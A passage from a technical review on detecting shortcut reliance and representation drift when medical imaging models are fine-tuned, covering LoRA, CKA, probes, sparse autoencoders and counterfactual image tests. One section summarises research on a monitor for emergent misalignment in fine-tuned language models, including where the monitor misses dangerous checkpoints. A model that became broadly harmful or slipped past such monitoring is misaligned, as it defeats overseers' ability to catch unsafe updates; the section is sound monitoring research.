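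Partial fine-tuning has had mixed results for RETFound, a foundation model for retinal images. Chakrapani and colleagues trained its top four layers on one type of retinal scan, and the AUC rose from 0.987 to 0.997 in tests at a single centre. Nouyed and colleagues trained its last two layers on another retinal dataset, and the AUC fell from 0.933 to 0.869, and from 0.799 to 0.595 on an outside dataset. Across the 473 studies that made controlled comparisons, Phuntsho and colleagues found no consistent ranking of fine-tuning methods by how much of the model they update.

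Full fine-tuning does not reliably remove an old shortcut either. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, the component that attends to corner text on chest X-rays continued to do so after both partial and full fine-tuning. But attention to the text does not show that the model relies on it. Switching off that component and two similar ones in a chest X-ray classifier changed the diagnosis in 9.8% of the images where the component attended to the corner and 11.7% of the others. The paper's explanation is that other components carry the same information, but the result would look the same if the diagnosis had never depended on the text.

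### Choosing what to update

Whoever updates the model can choose which weights to train and which data to train them on. They can combine any other method in the table with replay, which mixes old training cases with the new ones.

| Method | What can change | What it puts at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer only | The weight on each existing feature | Greater reliance on an encoded shortcut; poor fit to new scanners or patients |
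| Low-rank adapters (LoRA) | Features, through small additions to chosen layers | Distorted features, despite the small number of trained weights |
| Full fine-tuning | All features and their weights | Features that the local data do not exercise |
| Replay of old data | The mix of cases behind each training step | Survival of old shortcuts; anything the stored cases do not cover |

The fit in the first row can be very poor. *Revisiting 2D Foundation Models for Scalable 3D Medical Image Classification* (2025) compared training methods on two models for three-dimensional scans. The models had AUCs of 0.654 and 0.702 when only the output layer was trained, and 0.899 and 0.919 after full fine-tuning. AUCs with LoRA were in between.

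*Benchmarking Deep Learning and Vision Foundation Models* (2025) describes how LoRA adds small trainable matrices to particular layers. The original weights stay unchanged. For example, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, and LoRA might add a 1,000 by 8 matrix and an 8 by 1,000 matrix, which together have 16,000 weights. The number 8 is called the rank. The layer's output is the sum of the original calculation and the new one, so its features can change a great deal even though the original weights do not. Deleting the added matrices undoes the change exactly.

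Whether LoRA or full fine-tuning looks better can depend on LoRA's rank. On one set of skin images in *Medical Image Segmentation*, LoRA was 0.004 worse than full fine-tuning at rank 8 but 0.003 better at rank 32. On a set of bowel polyp images, it was 0.024 worse at rank 4 but 0.022 better at rank 32, though with only one training run at each rank. A claim that LoRA is safer or more accurate than full fine-tuning therefore means little unless it gives the rank.

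Replay addresses forgetting, the loss of an ability the model had before the update. Phuntsho and colleagues cite a study in which researchers trained a model to outline structures in one medical dataset after another. Combining replay with protection for important weights reduced average forgetting from 20.32% to 1.91%, but the study does not show how much of that reduction came from replay.

Whether replay also weakens a shortcut depends on which old cases the updater stores. In the example, 90% of the images with a marker came from diseased patients. Adding 1,000 old images, half diseased and half healthy, with the marker on half of each group would reduce that share to 70%. Adding 1,000 old images without markers would leave it at 90%, so the model could still treat a marker as a sign of disease. Hospitals may also lack access to the manufacturer's original training data, which would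 make replay harder.

### Shortcut reliance during training

These effects can build up within a single fine-tuning run. In *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, Dhayalkar (2026) followed them in DistilBERT and MiniLM, two small language models used for non-clinical text classification. The tasks were to judge whether a film review was positive and whether a sentence answered a question. About 80% of the training texts, but none of the validation texts, contained an added artificial word that matched the label. Dhayalkar fine-tuned each model for five epochs (passes through the training data).

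After each epoch, Dhayalkar used the gradient to estimate each word's influence on the output, called its attribution. The planted word's share of attribution peaked around the third epoch, while validation accuracy remained high. Peak accuracy was between 1.3 and 4.4 percentage points lower than in runs without the planted word. A hospital would have no shortcut-free run for comparison, though, and its validation images would probably contain the same shortcut as its training images.

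Attributions are also only indirect evidence of reliance, since the study did not test whether removing the planted word from a text changed the answer.

Dhayalkar proposes tracking how much the ranking of words by attribution changes from one epoch to the next, and treating the model as stable once the changes become small. All the runs reached this point at the third epoch, with or without the planted word, so stability does not distinguish a sound model from one that uses a shortcut. The timing is also uninformative, because the threshold is the median of the run's own four changes, so any five-epoch run whose changes shrink steadily will count as stable at epoch three.

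### When fine-tuning reduces reliance on shortcuts

Fine-tuning can also reduce the marker's weight, by the same arithmetic that increased it. If a developer fine-tuned Model C on 1,000 images with the marker on half of the diseased and half of the healthy ones, the pull on the marker's weight would be about −122. Data from several hospitals can have this effect if the hospitals use the marker differently and have similar disease rates. Similar rates matter because pooling hospitals with very different rates can make the hospital itself a shortcut, as it did for Zech and colleagues' pneumonia models.

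Full fine-tuning need not strengthen a shortcut, and some researchers have used it to reduce these effects. Phuntsho and colleagues describe work by Filiot and colleagues, who retrained all the weights of several pathology foundation models with the added goal of making them less sensitive to how laboratories prepare and scan slides. A measure of how far the models group images by biology rather than by medical centre rose from about 0.72 to 0.87, and performance on diagnostic tasks generally held steady or improved.

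Another method in the review, ScanGen, used the same tissue samples scanned on different machines. Any difference between the predictions for a sample must then come from the scanner, so this tests reliance on the scanner more directly. Researchers trained a small network on top of a frozen pathology model to give scans of the same sample similar representations. Variation in predictions between scanners fell from 0.389 to 0.121, while the AUC for detecting a cancer mutation rose from 0.738 to 0.768. But the main test used samples from the same collection, so the gain might not carry over to a new hospital.

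A model that is left alone keeps its faults and does not adapt to data drift. A pneumothorax model that relies on chest drains will keep missing untreated patients until someone retrains or replaces it. In Le and colleagues' experiment, the network missed more than a third of the cancers before the update.

Correcting a shortcut takes data that many hospitals will struggle to collect. Le and colleagues used 60 images from each combination of diagnosis and patch. In the marker example, only 5% of images are healthy with a marker and another 5% are diseased without one, so a hospital would need to label about 1,200 images to find 60 of each.

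## Comparing a model's internal representations before and after an update

Anyone with access to both versions of a model can compare their representations directly. The basic comparison needs only a set of images, without diagnoses, so it takes much less work than collecting and labelling conflict cases. It can also detect changes that leave accuracy the same.

### Running one panel through both versions

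The tester chooses a reference panel, a fixed set of cases to run through every version of the model. For each case, software records the numbers that a layer computes in the old version and in the new one. If the panel has 500 images and the layer has 2,048 units (each unit computes one number per image), the result is two tables, each with 500 rows and 2,048 columns. The tester does the same for other layers and calculates how similar each pair of tables is.

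Only the model's weights should differ between the two runs. A change in how the software crops or brightens images would also change the representations, and the tester could mistake this for an effect of fine-tuning. Many image networks compute each number in a representation at hundreds of positions in the image. Averaging over the positions keeps the tables small but can hide a change confined to one corner, where side markers usually are.

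If the marker appears mainly on diseased images, a stronger response to the marker is hard to distinguish from a stronger response to disease. Putting the marker on half of the diseased images and half of the healthy ones makes it possible to tell the two responses apart.

### Centred kernel alignment

The most common measure of similarity is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing networks. CKA does not try to match the units of one version with those of the other. It measures how similar each pair of cases is within each version, and then how well the two sets of similarities agree. The simplest form, linear CKA, is

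CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where X and Y are the two tables after the mean of each column has been subtracted. The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. The result runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (full agreement).

For example, a panel might have four images, one for each combination of diseased or healthy lung with or without a marker, and the layer being compared might have two units. The first unit gives 1 for a diseased lung and −1 for a healthy one in both versions of the model. The second unit gives 0 for every image in the old version, but in the new version it gives 1 when the marker is present and −1 when it is absent. Then ‖YᵀX‖² is 16, ‖XᵀX‖ is 4 and ‖YᵀY‖ is √32, or about 5.66, so CKA is 16 / (4 × 5.66), or about 0.71.

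A weaker response to the marker lowers CKA far less. CKA is 0.97 if the second unit gives 0.5 and −0.5, and 0.998 if it gives 0.25 and −0.25. The formula squares products of the units' responses, so the strongest features in a layer dominate the score. A marker that accounts for little of the layer's activity could therefore become important to the diagnosis while CKA stays close to 1.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, found the same weakness in CKA when they tested it on BERT, a language model. They split the representation in BERT's last layer into components and deleted them in order, starting with those that accounted for the least variation. They had to delete 97% of the components before the CKA difference from the original exceeded the difference between two copies of BERT trained from different random starting weights.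 By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the representation had fallen from 80% to 63%, where chance was 50%.

CKA stays the same if every number in a layer doubles. It also stays the same under a rotation, which mixes the units while preserving the distances between cases. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this property because networks trained from different starting weights can hold the same information in different units.

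A rotation can matter in an update, however. Suppose the first unit responds to the lung and the second to the marker, equally strongly, and the output layer uses only the first. If fine-tuning swapped the two units and left the output layer unchanged, the model would base its diagnosis on the marker, yet CKA would be exactly 1. Such a complete swap is unlikely, but CKA does not measure whether the next layer still uses the right information. Because a fine-tuned model starts from the old weights, its units often still correspond to the old ones, so a unit-by-unit comparison is a useful addition.

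Small panels can make CKA misleadingly high. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) approximate the score for two unrelated tables of random numbers, which is *P*/(*P* + *N* + 1) when both have *P* units and *N* cases. With 2,048 units, two unrelated representations would score about 0.91 on a panel of 200 images and 0.51 on 2,000. A corrected formula, debiased CKA, gives a score near zero in both cases. Murphy and colleagues also recommend shuffling the cases in one table as a control, since the debiased score should then fall to about zero.

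### Procrustes distance and Shesha

Orthogonal Procrustes distance is more sensitive to weak features. The software rotates one table until it matches the other as closely as possible, then adds up the squared differences that remain:

d(X, Y) = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖\*

The starred norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which describe how far it stretches space in each of several perpendicular directions. If the tester first scales each table so that its squared entries add up to 1, the distance ranges from 0 to 2. Half the distance can then be compared with 1 − CKA for the same two-unit layer.

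| Marker response, relative to lung response | Change by CKA (1 − CKA) | Change by Procrustes (d/2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| One quarter | 0.002 | 0.030 |
| One half | 0.030 | 0.106 |
| Equal | 0.293 | 0.293 |

A quarter-strength marker changes the Procrustes score about 15 times as much as it changes the CKA score. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, Procrustes distance crossed its threshold after about 85% of the components were deleted, which is earlier than CKA's 97% but still late. Procrustes distance also ignores rotations, so, like CKA, it would miss the swapped units.

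*The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) proposes a third measure, Shesha, which describes the stability of a single version of a model. The software randomly splits a layer's units into two halves and uses each half to calculate the distance between every pair of cases. Shesha is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances, averaged over 30 random splits. A high value means that cases that are close together in one half tend to be close together in the other. The tester can compare the values from before and after an update to see whether stability has fallen.

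Raju added increasing amounts of noise to the representations of 26 language models and recorded the noise level at which each measure first showed a 5% change. Shesha reached that threshold at a lower level than CKA in 19 models and at the same level in the other seven. The average levels were close, at 0.123 for Shesha and 0.136 for CKA. Procrustes distance reached the threshold earliest, at 0.040, but it also gave many more false alarms. When accuracy had fallen by less than 1%, it signaled drift 44% of the time, against 7.3% for both Shesha and CKA. A figure caption in the same paper gives 38.7% for Procrustes and 6.5% for Shesha. All three measures tracked the loss of accuracy about equally well, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.94.

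Those false-alarm rates are a poor guide to detecting shortcuts, because Raju counts an alarm as false whenever accuracy doesn't drop. An alarm about the change from Model A to Model B would have counted as false because both are 90% accurate. The tests also applied noise and other artificial disturbances to language models rather than updating clinical image models.

Raju also compared 23 language models before and after training to follow instructions, and Shesha measured about twice as much drift as CKA (25.1% against 12.9%). The two measures have different scales and the true amount of change was unknown, so this does not show that Shesha is better at detecting drift. Raju attributes the gap to Shesha's sensitivity to rotation. But for this comparison, Raju did not split the units and instead correlated the complete set of distances from one version with the set from the other, and rotation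 does not affect those distances.

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test of shortcuts in *ReSi*, a benchmark of 24 similarity measures. They trained groups of five networks on data with an artificial clue to the label. In one group the clue was always right, in another it was random, and in the rest it was right for a fixed share of examples. They ran the networks on test cases with random clues and checked whether networks from the same group had more similar representations than networks from different groups. For a small image network trained on everyday photographs, both CKA and Procrustes distance separated the groups perfectly, scoring 1.00. For BERT on film reviews, they scored only 0.38 and 0.43.

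The image result is encouraging, but the researchers trained those networks from scratch, which probably leaves larger differences than a brief fine-tuning run would. They also knew that the groups differed only in the clue. A tester who finds the same drop in similarity after a hospital's update would not know whether it came from a marker, a new patient group or better recognition of the disease. No measure was best on every task, but Jaccard similarity, a less common measure of how many of each case's nearest neighbours stay the same, did best overall on the image tests.

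### Drift in six versions of MedSAM

The most detailed medical evidence on drift comes from Haralovic and colleagues, who showed that fine-tuning MedSAM on skin photographs could harm its performance on breast images. The user draws a box around a structure in an image, and MedSAM outlines the structure. Its encoder processes the image, and its decoder turns the result into an outline.

The researchers trained on 80% of a collection of 2,594 skin photographs. They tried full fine-tuning, fine-tuning of the decoder only, and LoRA on either the whole model or the encoder only. They also tried visual prompt tuning, which trains the decoder and adds a few learned inputs to an otherwise frozen encoder, either at its first layer (shallow) or at every block (deep). They trained each version with accurate, slightly misplaced or randomly misplaced boxes, and repeated each run three times. The tests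 included 647 breast ultrasound images and 362 mammograms. The table gives the average change in Dice from the original MedSAM.

| Method | Skin photographs | Breast images |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, whole model | +0.021 | −0.176 |
| Shallow visual prompts | 0.000 | −0.172 |
| Deep visual prompts | −0.001 | −0.154 |
| Decoder only | −0.003 | −0.052 |
| LoRA, encoder only | −0.001 | −0.043 |
| Full fine-tuning | +0.007 | −0.018 |

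A developer who tested the methods only on skin photographs would have chosen the one that performed worst on breast images, because it performed best on skin.

Haralovic and colleagues used CKA to compare the model with the original layer by layer. On the breast images, the rank correlation between similarity and change in Dice ranged from 0.71 to 0.76 for parts of the decoder and its output, but was only 0.09 for the encoder. A single score averaged over the whole model could therefore have hidden the relevant drift.

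On the skin photographs, by contrast, similarity in the decoder layers had almost no relation to performance (−0.08), and versions whose encoders had changed more did slightly better (−0.28). The same amount of drift can therefore accompany worse performance on one kind of image and slightly better performance on another. A panel needs to include the kinds of case the update should leave unaffected as well as those it should improve.

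The 3,000 observations behind these correlations are not independent, because they come from only 54 fine-tuned models (six methods, three kinds of box and three repeats). Three of the methods account for most of the large losses, so the correlation may largely reflect differences between those three and the rest. The correlation is also with lost performance on unfamiliar images, and the researchers did not test for shortcuts.

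### Probes for scanners and sites

CKA, Procrustes distance and Shesha measure how much a representation has changed, but don't show which features were involved. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a frozen model's representations to detect one specific feature, such as the scanner used. The read-out experiments on age, sex and race used probes.

To compare two versions, the tester needs panel images with known scanners. For each layer of the old version, they train a probe to identify the scanner using images from some patients and test it on images from the others. They then do the same with the new version. If the probe's AUC in a late layer rises from 0.70 to 0.90, the scanner has become easier to identify from that layer. However, the scanner is often obvious from the image, so a probe may already score 1.00 before the update. Its score then cannot rise, even if the updated model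 relies more on the scanner.

A probe can show that a model encodes a feature, but not that the model relies on it. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) asked five models that answer questions about images whether chest X-rays showed a pneumothorax. Two of them, Qwen2.5-VL and HuatuoGPT-Vision, answered "no" for all 432 X-rays with the condition and all 432 without it. Yet a probe could detect the pneumothorax from both models' representations. Some of these patients had chest drains, so the probe may partly have detected the drain, but either way the information never changed the models' answers.

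Fine-tuning made a large difference in the same study. HuatuoGPT-Vision and a third model, Lingshu, are both medical fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-VL. Lingshu detected 67% of the pneumothoraces that the other two missed completely. Kale and Bajwa attribute the misses partly to a weaker representation of the disease and partly to suppression at the output. A probe can help identify a weaker representation, but identifying suppression requires checking the model's answers.

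The tester has to refit the probe after an update because a probe relies on what particular units encode. In the two-unit layer, a marker probe trained on the old version would use the second unit. If the update swapped the units' roles, the second unit would respond to the lung, and the old probe would fail even though the new version encoded the marker as clearly as before. A refitted probe would detect the marker using the first unit.

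Probes trained on a language model before fine-tuning often still work afterward. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that probes for a text's authorship worked almost as well on the fine-tuned models as on the originals. The average loss was at most 0.15 standard deviations, although the largest single loss was 0.54. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a similar pattern in earlier work, with exceptions. It therefore helps to run both the old probe and a new one trained on the updated model. If only the new probe works, the layer still encodes the feature but represents it differently. If neither works, the layer may no longer encode the feature in a form that a simple classifier can read.

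### Seventeen probes in MedCLIP

Probes can also show where in a network a shortcut may arise. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) studied the image network of MedCLIP, a foundation model trained on X-rays and medical reports. They froze the network and attached a probe to each of its 16 building blocks and to its final layer. The 17 probes predicted disease, not the scanner or the presence of a drain. They then compared the probes' confidence on images with and without a possible shortcut, measuring confidence as the distance of the predicted probability from 0.5.

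For pneumothorax on NIH X-rays, the final probe had an AUC of 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on those without. Confidence was low and similar for all groups until the 13th block, then rose most for diseased patients. Among healthy patients, it was higher for those with a drain. The drain result fits earlier work with artificial shortcuts, in which small, localised marks affected later layers and noise spread over the whole image affected earlier ones.

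The researchers also compared two scanner makes in a Spanish collection. They found no sign of a scanner shortcut for enlarged hearts. For pneumothorax, confidence spiked at the third block, as one might expect from scanner noise. But only four of the diseased test images came from one of the scanners, whose images also carried a printed "R", so the cause is unclear.

This is weak evidence of reliance. Confidence measures the prediction's distance from 0.5 in either direction, so higher confidence for a healthy patient with a drain could equally mean that the model was more certain the patient was healthy or that it wrongly predicted disease. Software generated the drain labels for healthy patients, and when the researchers inspected five images labelled as having no drain, three had one. They also studied one frozen model and did not compare it with an updated version. A comparison of versions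 would benefit from including early layers as well as late ones, since different shortcuts may appear at different depths.

### Finding features without choosing them first

Sparse autoencoders could, in principle, find features that no one thought to label, which probes cannot do. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's representation from a large dictionary of possible features, using only a few of them for each image. Researchers look at the images that activate a feature most strongly and name the feature accordingly, such as "ladder" or "red paint". They can then check which features become more or less active after fine-tuning.

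Morelli, Uselis and colleagues trained a dictionary of features on CLIP, a general model of images and text, and applied it to several fine-tuned versions of CLIP (*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, 2026). In the table, feature overlap is the share of dictionary entries active in the original model that are also active in the fine-tuned version.

| Version of CLIP | CKA with original | Variation the old dictionary fails to explain | Feature overlap |
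|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.19 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on drift | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.67 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the dictionary reconstructed the representation less accurately than guessing zero for every number would have. The overlap of 0.19 is therefore hard to interpret, because a dictionary that fits this poorly can't reliably identify what changed. The last row is more informative because the penalty kept the representation close enough to the original for the dictionary to still fit. CKA rounded to 1.00, yet a third of the active features were different. This is good evidence that individual features can change even when the CKA score is nearly perfect.

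Morelli and colleagues used the dictionary to design another penalty that discourages fine-tuning from activating features that were inactive in the original model. The model then adapts mainly by reweighting features it already has. This could help keep out a new shortcut, but it would not stop the model from giving more weight to a marker that the original already encoded.

Researchers have applied similar methods to language models. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model on mathematics mainly changed a small subset of dictionary entries. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) tracks drift with a frozen dictionary and treats any change in its entries as a real change in the model. Morelli and colleagues' results suggest first checking that the dictionary still fits the new version. The original dictionary for the language model Gemma 2B also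 described its chat version poorly.

A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary from both versions. An entry that helps to rebuild only the new version's representation may be something fine-tuning added. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested one such method on ten language models fine-tuned to behave unusually. It found a relevant entry in all ten, while older methods succeeded in at most six. The researchers confirmed each entry partly by altering its strength and watching how the model's behaviour changed, which comes closer to testing reliance than a probe does. But crosscoders need a lot of data. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) used about 200 million tokens (words or parts of words) to train one, whereas a hospital's panel might have a few hundred images.

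Medical work is at an earlier stage. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on two frozen foundation models, using 909,873 image slices from CT and MRI scans. An AI model described the 100 most coherent features of each dictionary from sample images. A second copy of that model then picked the right description out of five for 70 features of one foundation model and 83 of the other. The descriptions covered the type of scan, its plane, the anatomy and the patient's demographics, some of which are possible shortcuts.

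However, the scans showed normal anatomy and no disease, no clinician checked the descriptions, and the researchers did not compare versions of a model. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) applied the technique to another type of medical model. No one appears to have published a case of using a dictionary to find a new shortcut in an updated clinical model.

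### Tracking fixed directions in language models

A tester who knows which changes would be dangerous can track only those. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models that become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice. It tracks seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence.

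For each of seven traits, the researchers gave the original model instructions that either expressed or contradicted the trait, followed by the same 30 questions. The difference between the average representations under the two kinds of instruction gave the trait's direction. Every ten steps during fine-tuning, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far its average representation had moved along each direction. A second, simpler model used these seven numbers to predict how often the language model would give harmful answers, and raised an alarm when the predicted rate was above 6%.

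The researchers tested the monitor on 468 checkpoints (saved model versions) from fine-tuning on data they had not used to set up the monitor. It missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and raised false alarms on 5 of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). A monitor that used only the total size of the drift missed 24.0% of the dangerous checkpoints, and one that used seven random directions missed 43.9%.

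A matched experiment shows why the size of the drift was a poor guide to harmful behavior. The researchers fine-tuned models on either dangerous or harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In one model, the harmless answers caused 72% as much drift as the dangerous ones. Yet across all the models, less than 0.5% of responses were harmful after training on the harmless answers, compared with 7.4% to 26.4% after training on the dangerous ones.

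The monitor usually raised the alarm at the same checkpoint at which the harmful behaviour crossed the threshold (16 of 24 dangerous runs). It raised the alarm earlier in 4 runs and later in the other 4.

It also needed recalibration when the fine-tuning method or the model changed. After calibration on LoRA runs, it missed about 22% of the dangerous checkpoints from full fine-tuning. On a larger model, Qwen 14B, it missed all the dangerous checkpoints until the researchers recalibrated it with that model's own data, which reduced the misses to 16.4%. Recalibration did not solve the problem when the starting model was already harmful.

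A developer could try the same approach on an image model by defining a marker direction from pairs of images with and without the marker. Calibration would be harder because the developer would need a set of past updates with known reliance on the marker, whereas Nghiem and colleagues could measure harmful answers at every checkpoint. A device that already relied on the marker before its update might present the same difficulty as the language models that were harmful from the start.

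### Acting on a drift score

A drift score is hard to interpret without a point of comparison. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) makes this criticism of CKA and reports that CKA can differ considerably from a measure of whether one network's layers can work with another's. A CKA of 0.95 might be normal for one model and alarming for another. Developers can repeat the update several times, shuffling the training data differently each time, to see how much the scores vary. But if the data contain a marker that works as a shortcut, every resulting model may learn to use it. Fine-tuning another copy on data in which the marker is equally common in diseased and healthy patients gives a better comparison, if the developer has enough such data.

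An unusually large change, especially near the output or on cases the update should not have affected, is a good reason to test the new version further before release. Probes and dictionaries can suggest which features to test first. The change could also be an improvement, such as better recognition of a disease on a new scanner. Reviewers cannot tell from the score alone whether the model has improved or come to rely on a shortcut, or what that shortcut is.

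Those tests are needed even when the measured change is small. Suppose a hospital retrains only the output layer of Model A, whose frozen layers already encode the marker, producing Model C, which gives the marker as much weight as the lung. The frozen layers compute the same values as before, so CKA is 1, the Procrustes distance is 0, and every probe gives the same result. However, accuracy on the conflict cases has fallen from 90% to 45%.

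## Testing whether the updated model relies on a shortcut

Tests of reliance compare a model's answers, either between groups of real images or between two copies of an image that differ in one feature. They compare answers because an update can leave the model's internal layers unchanged, as it did with Model C. The simplest tests need the outputs of both the original and updated models, the correct diagnoses and a record of which images carry the suspected shortcut, so a hospital can run them without the model's weights. Other tests require image-editing software, the weights, or enough computing power to retrain the model many times.

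### Splitting the results by group

The tester runs both versions on the same labelled images and scores each scanner, site and marker group separately. The tester then splits the marker groups by diagnosis to isolate the conflict cases. Model C gets 45 fewer conflict cases right than Model A but 45 more of the other 900 images right (855 rather than 810), so overall accuracy does not change.

Error rates can reveal a change that AUC misses when images with and without the marker are scored separately. Model A and Model C both have an AUC of 0.90 in each group, because AUC depends only on how a model ranks images, and the marker can't change the ranking within a group if every image has it or none does. But sensitivity among images without the marker falls from 90% to 45%.

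With real X-rays too, the performance gap between groups can be almost the same in models that rely on a shortcut to very different degrees. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, trained models to detect fluid around the lungs on datasets that varied in how strongly the direction of the X-ray beam was linked to fluid. The AUCs for the two beam directions differed by 0.081 for models trained on the weakest link and by 0.084 for those trained on the strongest. Edited images showed that the models trained on the strongest link relied on beam direction far more.

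Error rates for each group also show how a gap arose. In the example from Yang and colleagues, a model wrongly cleared sick women more often than sick men at a second hospital. The rate had risen by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. A tester can likewise calculate how much each group's error rate changed between two versions of a model. Reporting only the gap would be risky, because an update can close it by making the model worse for the group it used to serve better.

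Someone has to label features that the image file does not record, but this does not always take a specialist. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) includes non-experts' chest-drain labels for some pneumothorax cases in CheXpert, a Stanford collection of X-rays. Those labels identify patients with a pneumothorax and no drain. A tester would also need patients with a drain and no pneumothorax, the other type of conflict case.

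### Matched test sets

In a matched test set, the marker appears equally often in images of diseased and healthy patients, so it no longer predicts the disease. From the original 1,000 images, a tester could keep the 50 in each conflict group and randomly choose 50 from each of the other two groups. On these 200 images, Model A is right 90% of the time, Model B 50% and Model C 70%. Averaging the accuracy of the four groups in the full set gives the same figures without discarding any images.

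Matching can cover several features at once. Badgeley and colleagues matched hip-fracture patients on hospital circumstances, and their model's AUC fell to chance. But the number of suitable patients shrinks quickly as features are added. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 possible combinations, and a combination is useful only if it includes both diseased and healthy patients.

Matching can also make the task harder for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. Doctors may order an urgent X-ray because a patient shows signs of a fracture, so healthy patients with urgent orders may be the hardest to tell from fracture patients. A low score on a matched set therefore doesn't prove that the model relies on a shortcut. Comparing two versions on the same matched set is more informative because the difficult cases are the same for both. If an update leaves accuracy unchanged on the ordinary test set but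 lowers it from 90% to 70% on the matched one, it has probably increased the model's reliance on one of the matched features.

### Adding the marker to 400 healthy images

Editing an image tests reliance more directly, because the tester can change the marker without changing the patient's anatomy. Adding the marker to images of healthy patients shows which false alarms it causes, and removing it from images of patients with the disease shows which diagnoses depended on it. Removal can miss reliance if other cues identify the same ward, because the model may still reach the same answer.

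Suppose a tester adds the marker to 400 healthy images that lack it. The old version changes its answer on 8 of them, and the new version changes its answer on 48, including 4 of those 8.

| | New version changes | New version does not change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version changes | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Old version does not change | 44 | 348 | 392 |
| Total | 48 | 352 | 400 |

The share of changed answers rises from 2% to 12%. Because both versions saw the same images, the tester should compare them image by image. Only the 44 images on which the new version alone changed and the 4 on which the old version alone changed distinguish the two. The paired difference is (44 − 4)/400, or 10 percentage points. Its standard error is

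√(44 + 4 − (44 − 4)²/400) / 400 = √44 / 400

or about 1.7 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6.8 to 13.2 points.

McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the difference. If both versions were equally sensitive to the marker, those 48 images should split about evenly. The test statistic is (44 − 4)²/(44 + 4), or 1,600/48, which is about 33. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time and a value as high as 33 less than once in 100 million.

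The result shows that the new version reacts more to the edit, but not necessarily that it relies more on the marker. The tester should also paste a blank patch of the same size in the same place. If the patch changes the new version's answer on 45 images, the update has probably made the model sensitive to any disturbance in that corner. If it changes the answer on only 10, the marker itself is the likely cause. The direction of the changes is another clue, since a marker that the model associates with disease should turn "healthy" into "diseased", not the reverse.

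The tester should also record the model's probabilities, because counting changed answers misses smaller effects. For example, if the model reports disease above a probability of 0.5, a marker that raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.4 does not change the answer. The rate of extra false alarms in practice will be lower than 12% if only some healthy patients have the marker. If one in ten has it, the marker would cause about 12 false alarms per 1,000 healthy patients with the new version, compared with 2 with the old one.

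Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a similar measure, the spurious score. They start with images that lack the feature and that the model does not assign to the class linked with it. They then add the feature and calculate the share of images that the model now assigns to that class. In their experiments, they treated a model as relying on the feature if the score was above 0.85 and as normal if it was below 0.1. If both versions had classified all 400 images as healthy before the edit, the scores would be 0.02 and 0.12. The updated model's score would be clearly higher but still far below 0.85, so a cut-off designed to separate extreme cases is a poor guide to an update.

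Real pairs of images avoid editing artefacts. Researchers have made such pairs by photographing moles before and after inking them, and by scanning the same tissue on different machines. A hospital can collect more pairs for shortcuts that staff can add or remove safely, but it can't justify giving patients a second X-ray just to test the software.

### Edits made by generative models

Testers can easily paste a marker into the corner of an image, but a scanner's style or a patient's position is harder to change because it affects the whole image. For these, testers can use generative models to produce counterfactuals, which show how the same patient's image might have looked under other conditions.

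In their main experiment, Xing and colleagues built ten training sets with increasingly strong links between beam direction and fluid, and trained models on each. They then used a generative model to change the beam direction in every test image. The share of answers that changed rose from 11% with the weakest link to 47% with the strongest, while the AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84. Ordinary changes, such as flipping the image or adjusting its colours, had a roughly constant effect across the ten sets, so the increase was specific to beam direction.

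The 11% is harder to interpret. The paper describes the weakest setting as unbiased, but in that training set 17.9% of patients imaged with the beam entering from the back had fluid, compared with 9.9% of those imaged from the front, so the models could have learned a mild shortcut even there. The edits may also have changed more than the beam direction. In a check of the generative method, the edited images had the requested direction 99.6% of the time, but a separate classifier's prediction of fluid matched the patient's original label only 72.6% of the time. Some of those mismatches are the classifier's mistakes. In others, the edit may have added or removed signs of fluid, and a sound model should then change its prediction.

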